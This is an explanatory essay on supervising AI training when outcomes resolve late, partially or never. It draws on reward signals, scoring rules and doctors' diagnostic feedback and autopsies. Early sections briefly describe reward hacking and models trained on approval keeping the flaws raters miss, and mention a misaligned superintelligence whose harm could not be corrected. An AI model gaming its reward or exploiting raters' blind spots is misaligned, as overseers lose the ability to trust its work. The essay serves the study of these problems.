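# Supervising AI on tasks whose outcomes resolve slowly or never

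## What does it mean for an outcome to arrive late, in part or never?

Developers train AI models largely by marking their work, and users decide how far to trust the models in much the same way. Anyone can check a sum or a short computer program within seconds, but it is much harder to mark a forecast about next year, a decision to refuse a loan or a recommendation to remove a tumour. The *outcome* of a piece of work is the fact that would show whether it was correct or useful, and *resolution* is the moment when that fact becomes known. A sum resolves as soon as someone checks it, and the forecast resolves after a year. Lending decisions resolve only for the applicants who received loans, and what the tumour would have done if left in place may never be known. Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they often never hear how an illness ended after they send a patient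 home.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model uses billions of numbers, called parameters, to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each answer a number, the *reward signal*. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so, and moves on to the next question.

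Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and gets two right. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used version of the method, subtracts this average from each answer's reward. Before rescaling, each right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one gets a push of −0.25. If all eight answers are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

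Training moves the parameters towards whatever raised the reward, whether or not the reward measured what the developer wanted. When a model raises its reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*. The reward also has to exist at the time of the update, which is the first problem with slow outcomes.

The number can come from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes human feedback training (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a model on examples until it follows instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they run the trial-and-error loop with the reward model as the scorer, since no team could rate every answer the loop produces.

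The other source of reward is an automatic check, which gives a *verifiable reward*. A program compares the model's final number with the known answer, or runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. A check costs almost nothing and returns the same score every time. A model also can't raise its score through flattery, provided that passing the check really is the goal. Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?* that the more verifiable a task is, the more developers can improve a model at it.

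According to a statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main problem with human ratings is that they are noisy and differ from rater to rater. With automatic checks, successes may be rare, as with the eight wrong answers, and a check usually captures only a narrow part of quality. The survey treats the two as complements, but neither can measure a slow outcome before it resolves. An automatic check needs an answer that somebody already has, and human raters who give a score before resolution are rating how good the work looks.

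### Late, partial and never

In December 2026 an analyst asks a model how likely it is that British inflation will be above 3% in December 2027. The question has a clear answer, but the outcome is *late* because the statistics office won't publish it until January 2028. Nobody can compute a reward before then, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Trial and error would be too slow anyway, since training takes thousands of updates and this question provides data for only one.

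A bank that screens loan applicants with a model sees whether the people it accepted repay, but, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, it never sees what the people it refused would have done. The outcome is *partial* because it resolves for only some cases, and the bank's decisions determine which ones. The bank learns of mistaken acceptances when borrowers default but can't tell which refusals were mistaken, so a model can look accurate on approved applicants and be much less accurate on everyone who applies. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds the same pattern in school admissions, hiring, health care and bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released him.

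A screening scan can find a small lung tumour in someone with no symptoms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have killed the patient, and doctors call finding one of these overdiagnosis. But patients whose scans show cancer generally get treatment, so, as *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* observes, nobody can determine what the tumour would have done if left alone. Whether it would have killed the patient is therefore an outcome that never arrives, and *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening* describes the question as almost impossible to settle for an individual case. Researchers can still estimate how often overdiagnosis happens across a population. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) does so by comparing cancer rates between people who were invited to screening and people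 who were not. Such an estimate is valuable for health policy but much less useful as a reward for training an AI, because it cannot be used to identify which of a thousand recommendations to treat was unnecessary.

Other outcomes go unobserved because the only way to observe them is to let the harm happen. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with people's. No one can deploy it, observe the catastrophe and then correct its parameters.

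Whether an outcome arrives in part or never depends partly on what people are willing to do to observe it. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but a hospital cannot leave lung cancers untreated to collect data.

### Crisp and fuzzy work

Delay and difficulty of judgement are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because hard real-world tasks often have both. The inflation forecast is slow to resolve, but the published figure will settle whether it was right. Judges can disagree about other work even when it is complete on the day the model delivers it and everything they need is on the page.

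*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the second property as a range, an idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. At one end are *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. At the other end are *fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, where the criteria are hard to write down and reasonable experts may differ.

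A fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria of success, can still be easy to judge. Almost nobody could write a rule for what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everybody can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, say most writing is also fuzzy but easy to judge, and they think this is why models trained on human ratings write competently. The troublesome tasks are those they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

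The word "systematically" matters in that definition because independent mistakes tend to cancel out when a developer hires more raters. If the raters all make the same mistake, such as trusting an argument because it is long and confident, hiring more only makes the wrong verdict look more secure. Training a model to win approval makes the problem worse, because it removes the faults that raters notice and keeps those they miss. The work looks better, but approval becomes a worse guide to correctness. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about assessments of whether an advanced AI is safe to deploy.

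Their evidence for flawed judgement comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. The example is open to argument, since physicists who knew that light behaves as a wave had some reason to expect a medium. But it does show a late outcome correcting a fuzzy judgement, because later experiments corrected expert opinion.

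Griffin makes a similar point about ordinary work. It is hard to say whether a document on company culture is good, but a firm could in principle look at the document's effect on profit. A research idea is also hard to evaluate on its own, but it eventually either leads to better benchmark results or doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks therefore acquire a measurable outcome over time. However, profit depends on many things besides one document, and working out which earlier decision caused a later result, known as *credit assignment*, is a separate problem.

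When there is no outcome to wait for, supervision depends on judgement, which can be unreliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research. The researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The paper estimated how often researchers outside a pair would prefer the same one of two proposals as the pair did. Before discussion, this agreement was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. It was 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, which were also filtered for a clear gap in scores. On that set, the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

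The 77% therefore describes comparisons selected for being relatively easy to agree on, and researchers can agree and still be wrong. Some researchers disagreed because they had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work. Those disagreements are forecasts that an experiment could test, and running it would turn part of the fuzzy question into one whose answer arrives late.

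### Scoring stated confidence

When outcomes do resolve, marking each forecast right or wrong is often too crude. A model that gives an event a 90% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if the event doesn't happen, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. Judging whether the model's confidence is accurate therefore takes many forecasts. A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance are true.

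Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 60% of days in some town. A forecaster who says 60% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. These forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call *sharpness*, because they never move away from the average towards 0 or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery aim for forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

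A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a single number that reflects both qualities. The choice of rule matters because the most obvious one rewards exaggeration. It sets a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 60%, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while one who says the event is certain has an expected penalty of only 0.40. A model trained with this rule would learn to exaggerate too.

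A *proper scoring rule* removes that incentive, because the expected score is at its best when the forecaster states its true belief. Gneiting and Raftery write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected reward for announcing P when one believes Q. If only the honest forecast reaches the best value, the rule is *strictly* proper. Two rules of this kind are in wide use:

- The **Brier score** is the squared gap (x − p)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 or 0. It is a penalty, so lower is better.
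- The **log score** is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Suppose that a model gives 90% to a large group of events and 60% of them happen. The Brier penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when an event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 when it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. An honest forecast of 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.24. The log score also favors the honest forecast. Its expected value is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98 for the 90% forecast, compared with −0.67 for 60%. The table adds a forecaster who gives the same events 99%.

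| Stated probability | Brier penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.98 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.85 |

Even a perfectly honest forecaster scores 0.24 on average, because the events are uncertain. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives the general formula for this score, p(1 − p). Overconfidence adds the square of the gap between the stated and true probabilities, which here is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, the difference between the two forecasters' scores. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses this result to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same scale. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, and many people now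 report half of it, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes.

The Brier and log scores treat near-certain forecasts differently. Moving from 90% to 99% raises the expected Brier score only from 0.33 to 0.39 but almost doubles the expected log loss. If a model gives an event zero probability and the event happens, its log score is minus infinity. Developers who fear confident errors may want so severe a penalty, though a single bad forecast can then dominate an average.

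Some rewards only check whether the model picked the more likely side. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%. A model trained on it gets the same reward for saying 60% as for saying 99%, so it doesn't learn from the reward how confident to be.

Each of these scores contains the term x, the result. If the outcome arrives late, x is missing until the outcome resolves. If it arrives in part, x exists only for a selected group of cases. If it never arrives, x never gets a value and the score can't be computed.

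When outcomes arrive late, developers can train on events that have already resolved, trace results back to earlier decisions, or use early measurements as stand-ins. When outcomes arrive only in part, they can use statistical corrections and deliberate spot checks. When outcomes never arrive, they have to rely on human judgement of simulated consequences or single steps, rubrics and AI judges, debate, or training on easier tasks. Feedback programmes for doctors mostly deal with late and partial outcomes, by passing on results that exist but had not reached the doctor who made the decision.

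## What happened to doctors' judgement when they did not learn how cases ended?

A doctor who tells a patient that back pain is only a strain usually hears nothing more about it. Gordon Schiff, a Boston physician who studies diagnostic error, told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that such a patient can end up at another hospital with an abscess beside the spinal cord without the first doctor ever finding out. Patients who are angry about a mistake may not come back, so the doctor sometimes learns of it only from a malpractice suit.

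Engineers call a system open-loop when it doesn't use its results to correct itself. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour however warm the room gets. Schiff applied the term to diagnosis in a 2008 article. According to HealthDay's *Physicians Lack Feedback on Accuracy of Diagnoses*, he argued that clinicians have no systematic way to learn how their diagnoses turned out, and that one barrier to learning this is doctors' reluctance to give and receive criticism.

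### How the outcome gets lost

Nearly every patient in a teaching hospital sees several doctors, so the doctor who made the first diagnosis has often gone off shift by the time a test contradicts it. Other patients go to a different clinic. Many recover from illnesses that would have cleared up anyway, so a wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one. Some die, and nobody performs an autopsy.

The outcomes that doctors do hear about are a biased sample of their cases. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on how doctors keep up their skills, points out that patients may avoid a doctor whose error harmed them. Doctors learn of other errors by accident, for instance when they run into a colleague.

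Suppose a doctor diagnoses muscle strain in 100 patients and is wrong about five of them. Three of the five go to other hospitals, one gets better without treatment and one comes back. The doctor learns of only one mistake and would naturally count the other four as successes, so an error rate of 5% looks like 1%. Singh and Sittig (2014) use the subtitle "no news is not necessarily good news" to warn against this assumption in *Were My Diagnosis and Treatment Correct?*

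Doctors who hear nothing more about a case keep assuming that their diagnosis was correct, partly because it usually was. *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* (Berner and Graber, 2008) observes that doctors make most diagnoses by fast, automatic reasoning and get most of them right. But without learning how cases ended, they can't tell which diagnoses were wrong. *The Path to Diagnostic Excellence Includes Feedback to Calibrate How Clinicians Think* (Meyer and Singh, 2019) presents feedback as the way to bring doctors' confidence into line with their accuracy. Without it, doctors have to rely on their own sense of what they know, and *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports that the poorest performers in a field judge their own knowledge least accurately.

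### Confidence and accuracy in written cases

Researchers gave 118 general internists from across the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder, to measure how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Each case was revealed in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Although their accuracy was about nine-tenths lower on the harder cases, their average confidence was only about a tenth lower, at 6.4 compared with 7.2.

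A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 is not quite the same as a stated probability of 64%, and with only two harder cases, the 5.8% depends heavily on which cases the researchers picked. The small drop in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what a 6 means to each doctor. The doctors had some sense of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference material on the harder cases. But the more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested, so a doctor who is confidently wrong may be less likely to order the test that would reveal the mistake.

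An earlier experiment gives a less one-sided picture. The researchers wrote up 36 difficult cases and gave nine each to 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty physicians. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list. They then measured the correlation between confidence and correctness, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and approaches 1 as the relationship gets stronger. It was 0.12 for students, 0.10 for faculty and 0.04 for residents, and the residents' figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

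These participants were more often unsure of a correct diagnosis than sure of a wrong one, though they were still overconfident on 17% of cases. Doctors' confidence is therefore not always too high, but in this experiment it was a poor guide to whether they were right. The faculty, with many more years of practice, did no better on this measure than the students. This is consistent with the idea that practice without feedback teaches doctors little about their own accuracy. Another possible reason, suggested by the researchers, is that the cases were so hard for the students that they knew when they were guessing. Neither experiment varied how much feedback doctors had received, so neither can show how a lack of feedback affected them.

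### Weather forecasters and pneumonia

People who believe that good judgement depends on feedback usually point to weather forecasters. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast. The US National Weather Service has issued such probabilities to the public since 1965.

Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, tested whether experienced forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee could also put probabilities on temperatures. Some of the forecasters first named a temperature that they thought the actual high or low was equally likely to fall above or below. They then divided the range on each side, and divided it again, to get an interval they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance.

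| Stated chance that the interval holds the temperature | How often it did in Denver | How often it did in Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 73.5% | 79.4% |

Only two forecasters in Denver and three in Milwaukee used this method, but the probabilities they gave were close to how often the outcomes occurred. In Denver, the forecasters' central estimates of the daily high were off by 3.8°F on average, compared with 9.8°F for estimates based on the typical high for that month in earlier years. A later paper, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977), concluded from experiments and routine forecasts that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

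Doctors did worse in an outpatient clinic, where they overestimated the chance that patients had pneumonia, according to *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981). But they did give more weight to symptoms that predicted pneumonia better, and they appeared to account correctly for how common the disease was.

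A companion paper, *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981), suggests how experience could mislead doctors who reason well. The doctors in the clinic relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't X-ray every patient who had it. The paper found that they preferred the signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed. Those signs predicted the disease less accurately than the signs associated with it among all patients.

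Suppose, for example, that half of all pneumonia patients have a fever, and that a doctor X-rays only patients with a fever. Every patient the doctor diagnoses with pneumonia will then have a fever, and the doctor will conclude that fever is an excellent sign of the disease. Pneumonia patients without a fever go home without an X-ray, so the doctor never learns that they had it. More years of practice would add more confirming cases and make the doctor surer. This error is called *verification bias*. It arises when the cases whose outcomes people check differ from those they don't, and statisticians have ways to correct for it.

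### Does feedback explain the difference?

The comparison between forecasters and doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two jobs differ in much more than feedback.

Missing a serious illness does far more harm than investigating a harmless one. *Physicians Estimates of the Probability of Myocardial Infarction* (Tierney, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 1986) followed 492 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors sent 149 of them to intensive care, including 53 of the 61 who turned out to have heart attacks. Only 36% of those admitted had one, but a doctor who wants to avoid sending heart attack patients home should accept many false alarms. Similar caution could inflate the probability a doctor states if the doctor is really thinking about whether to act. *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (Christensen-Szalanski) found that most doctors seemed to treat a patient as having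 pneumonia above a certain probability, and that this cutoff differed widely between doctors.

Weather forecasters have their own reasons to adjust the probabilities they report. Murphy and Winkler (1974) surveyed 689 forecasters in *Probability Forecasts*, and about half said that their impressions of how the public understood rain forecasts affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts towards certainty and others towards the long-run average.

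How common the event is also matters. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. If 23% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the symptom has a 54% chance of having it. If only 3% do, the chance is 11%. A doctor who judged a rare disease by the symptom alone would greatly overestimate its probability. But Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's doctors seemed to account correctly for how common the disease was, so neglecting this is probably not the main reason for their overestimates. Doctors would still have few confirmed cases of a rare disease to learn from.

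The forecasters' task was probably easier too. They answered the same few questions day after day, and computer models gave them a probability to start from. The Denver and Milwaukee forecasters also had, on average, more than five years' practice at putting their uncertainty into numbers, which doctors seldom have to do. Murphy and Winkler's *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973) listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments.

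Comparing the same people on two tasks avoids some of these problems. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the city. The forecasts for single gauges were quite reliable, but those for the whole area were considerably too low.

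Rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area, so the area forecast should never be lower than the highest forecast for a single gauge. It should often be higher, because showers often wet one suburb and miss another. An early analysis by Murphy and Winkler found that forecasters gave the same number for both on 685 of 770 occasions, and a lower number for the area on 59.

The weather, the forecasters and the consequences of error were the same for both questions, but the forecasters had years of results for the single-gauge question and few for the area question, because the Weather Service normally measured rain at one official gauge in each forecast area. This fits with the idea that feedback produced their calibration, and it suggests that calibration on one question may not carry over to a closely related one. However, the forecasters may have confused the two definitions. In the survey,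 35.6% of forecasters said they would prefer to define a rain forecast as the chance of rain anywhere in the area, which was not the official meaning.

Feedback also helps more with some tasks than others. Researchers asked 56 paediatricians at different stages of training to predict the results of 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Positive results were about equally common, at 28.6% and 32.9%. Paediatricians with more training were better calibrated on the X-rays and better at separating patients who would test positive from those who wouldn't. Their predictions for throat cultures didn't improve regularly with training. A doctor who orders either test normally sees the result, so missing feedback is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the appearance of a sore throat gives little indication of what will grow in the laboratory.

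This evidence makes it likely that missing and selective feedback harms doctors' judgement, but it can't show how large the harm is. Measuring that would require trials that give feedback to some doctors and not to others.

### The autopsy as an outcome check

When a patient dies, a pathologist can open the body and compare what is there with the doctors' diagnosis. The autopsy is medicine's traditional *reference standard* for fatal illness, the procedure people accept as showing the truth. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* (van den Tweel and Wittekind, 2015) traces this use back to Giovanni Morgagni, an eighteenth-century Italian anatomist who described 640 autopsies and matched his findings in each with the patient's symptoms in life.

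In the first half of the twentieth century, major academic hospitals autopsied more than half of the patients who died there, and some autopsied almost 90%. *Closing the gap* (Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most hospitals now autopsy fewer than 5%. Accrediting bodies dropped their minimum autopsy rates, and insurers often don't pay for autopsies, which can cost several thousand dollars. Doctors worry about lawsuits and about upsetting families. Many also believe that modern scans have made autopsies unnecessary, and this confidence in their diagnoses has helped to remove a way of checking them.

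Partida Contreras and colleagues studied 4,229 deaths at their own hospital in El Paso, Texas, where the autopsy rate fell from 3.9% in 2019 to 0.57% in 2025. Annual consents rose from 27 to 48 over that period while autopsies fell from 14 to four, so unwilling families were not the main cause. The researchers checked 140 consent forms and classed 40% as low quality, because staff had left out details such as a signature or had misjudged whether the case qualified. Pathologists had taken part in only two of the 140. Most of the 40 resident doctors they surveyed agreed that autopsies were valuable, but 95% had never attended one.

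Partida Contreras and colleagues report that, across many studies, roughly 20% to 30% of autopsies still reveal a major discrepancy, meaning an important diagnosis that the doctors missed. At that rate, El Paso's four autopsies in 2025 would have revealed about one major discrepancy for the whole hospital.

*Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) found major discrepancies in 51 of 267 autopsies at a South African hospital, or 19.1%. Of the 51, 45 were class I, meaning that the right diagnosis would have changed the treatment and might have prolonged the patient's life, rather than class II, meaning that it would have made no difference. In one class I case, the doctors had diagnosed a complication of diabetes, but the patient had bacterial meningitis. The true rate of major discrepancies may be higher, because the 267 include autopsies with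 records too incomplete to compare.

These percentages describe patients who had autopsies, so they are not the error rate for all patients who die. Doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them, and puzzling deaths are more likely to involve a mistake. Shojania and colleagues examined this problem in a 2003 review of 53 sets of autopsies. The median rate of major errors was 23.5%, but according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a bulletin for hospitals, individual rates ran from 4.1% to 49.8%.

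The review then estimated that a modern American hospital would find major errors in 24.4% of autopsies if it examined 5% of deaths, but in only 8.4% if it examined every death. In a hospital with 1,000 deaths, there would be about 84 major errors in all. Fifty autopsies chosen at random would find about four of them, while 50 chosen by doctors in the usual way would find about 12. Selecting cases therefore finds more errors per autopsy, but the resulting percentage overstates doctors' overall error rate, and about 72 errors would still go undiscovered.

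The selection of cases for autopsy also makes trends hard to interpret. Partida Contreras and colleagues describe the discrepancy rate as fairly stable over the decades, but after adjusting for autopsy rates and the mix of cases, Shojania and colleagues found that errors had become less common. Both can be true, because as autopsies become rarer, doctors may reserve them for more doubtful cases, which could keep the raw percentage up while diagnosis improves.

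Autopsies have other weaknesses as a check on diagnosis. Pathologists make mistakes too, and van den Tweel and Wittekind knew of no study that had measured how often. They also knew of no evidence that autopsies improve the care of later patients, which they call a matter of faith. One reason may be that the findings often don't reach anyone who could use them. Reports can take months, and most then sit in record departments without systematic review. Mark Graber, the co-author of the review on overconfidence, suggests in the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Feedback, on the Learning Curve to Improved Diagnosis* that autopsies may teach humility more than practical lessons. A doctor who has seen an autopsy overturn a diagnosis may stop to think next time, even if the next patient has a different disease.

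### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people, such as firefighters, who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that what the expert can see predicts what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that how confident an expert feels is not a reliable sign that both conditions hold.

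Forecasting rain at a familiar gauge offers both regular signs and a good chance to learn them. Pneumonia also has regular signs, but a doctor who X-rays only some patients gets a poor chance to learn them. With throat cultures, the doctor sees the results, but the visible signs may not predict them well enough. In that case, more feedback would mainly teach the doctor to be less certain.

Kahneman and Klein also retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His feedback was prompt and clear, but his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself.

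## Which interventions gave doctors the missing feedback, and did they work?

The easiest way to give doctors feedback is to use old cases, because their outcomes are already known. Hospitals can also tell doctors what happened to their own patients, which takes longer but is closer to their everyday work. Whether either method works depends on what researchers measure. Feedback might make doctors more accurate, make their confidence better match their accuracy, or make their patients healthier, and it can do one of these without the others.

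### Practice cases with known answers

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished the experiment. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five answers such as a tumour, fluid around the lung or nothing abnormal. After each X-ray, one group received no feedback, one learned whether the answer was right, and one saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

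| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct on the next ten | Average confidence | R², all cases | R², easy cases | R², difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

R² measures how closely confidence and accuracy followed a straight line, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Feedback strengthened the relationship, but 0.19 is still weak, and on difficult cases confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated in every group. The test included only two difficult X-rays, though, so it could easily have missed an improvement.

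R² also can't show whether confidence is too high overall, because interns who were all 20 points too confident could still get a perfect score. On average, interns without feedback were about 57% confident and 49% correct, while both groups with feedback were about 64% confident and 65% or 68% correct. The gap closed mainly because accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while confidence rose by only about six. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns got better at judging their own confidence or only at reading X-rays. The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show how long the gains last.

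A similar method did not help doctors working on harder written cases. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 12 cases to 69 trainee general practitioners. Half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each case and compared it with their own. That half got 43% of the cases right, compared with 42% for the other half, and their confidence matched their accuracy no better than the other half's did.

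The trainees who saw the answers were slightly less overconfident on average, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers separated right answers from wrong ones, they found that the two groups were almost equally overconfident on wrong answers, but the trainees who had seen their mistakes were more underconfident on right ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that these trainees became more cautious about everything, without getting better at recognising which of their answers were wrong. The researchers decided to analyse right and wrong answers separately after seeing the main result, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test.

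The same explanation casts doubt on an earlier experiment in which feedback improved doctors' calibration. Its cases were easy, so participants could have looked well calibrated by learning that they were usually right and reporting high confidence every time. The two experiments also differed in how much feedback on one case could help with the next. The interns saw the same five answers repeatedly. Each of the trainees' 12 cases involved a different disease, and learning that one patient had chronic pancreatitis doesn't help a doctor diagnose the next patient's rash.

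*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) separated learning about a subject from learning about one's own judgement. In the study, 84 psychology students, not doctors, looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph comparing their stated probabilities with their results, plus a few minutes of personal advice, such as to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged another 100 slides.

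On the harder slides, the personal graph cut overconfidence from 19 percentage points to 11 but hardly changed accuracy. The lecture raised accuracy from 57% to 71% but left overconfidence at about 18 points. On the easier slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11 because the students' confidence grew faster than their knowledge. Even so, the lecture improved the average Brier score on the harder slides more than the graph did (from 0.29 to 0.23, versus 0.29 to 0.26), because students who knew more could better tell the periods apart.

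Asking people to think harder, without showing them any outcomes, had a similar effect to the lecture. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), medical students in Brazil diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some then listed the evidence for and against their first answer and considered two alternatives. They finished with 49.7% correct, compared with 38.4% for students who did a word puzzle instead, but they were not clearly better calibrated. About half of the difference in accuracy existed before anyone reflected, and the researchers assigned whole classes to each group instead of randomising individual students.

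### Results from doctors' own patients

An emergency doctor who admits a patient hands the case to ward colleagues and learns the outcome only by looking it up. One clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (Butler, Taft and colleagues, 2024) called this habit "chart stalking". Hospitals can automate the search, but getting doctors to keep using the results is harder.

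Butler and colleagues built a tool called Dx-Connect to give clinicians at the University of Utah feedback on their pneumonia diagnoses. It reads the hospital's records and compares the emergency diagnosis with the chest imaging report and the diagnosis at discharge. It shows each clinician how often the three agreed, how colleagues did and which cases to review.

The choice of reference standard made a large difference. Among patients with an emergency diagnosis of pneumonia, 65% had chest imaging that supported it, but only 26% left hospital with that diagnosis. Butler and colleagues call the discharge diagnosis an imperfect standard, and disagreement with it doesn't always mean that the first doctor was wrong. Emergency doctors sometimes treat a patient for pneumonia as a precaution. One clinician reviewed a disputed case and found that the original note read "possible pneumonia". The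 tool classified diagnoses only as yes or no, so its feedback did not account for that uncertainty.

The researchers interviewed 11 clinicians, who generally liked the tool, though some trusted its figures completely and others doubted that they meant anything. The study did not measure whether diagnoses or patient outcomes improved. Dx-Connect also covered only patients admitted to hospital, so a doctor who sent someone home with undetected pneumonia would not learn of the mistake from the tool if the patient never returned.

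Doctors may also reject feedback because it feels like an accusation. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, tried to avoid this by calling missed diagnoses "learning opportunities" and having supervisors discuss them in private. Hardeep Singh, a researcher on diagnostic error, said in ACP Hospitalist's *Replace diagnostic errors with excellence* that no one became defensive. This suggests that doctors may listen to feedback given this way, but Singh helped lead the project, and his account doesn't show that the doctors' diagnoses improved.

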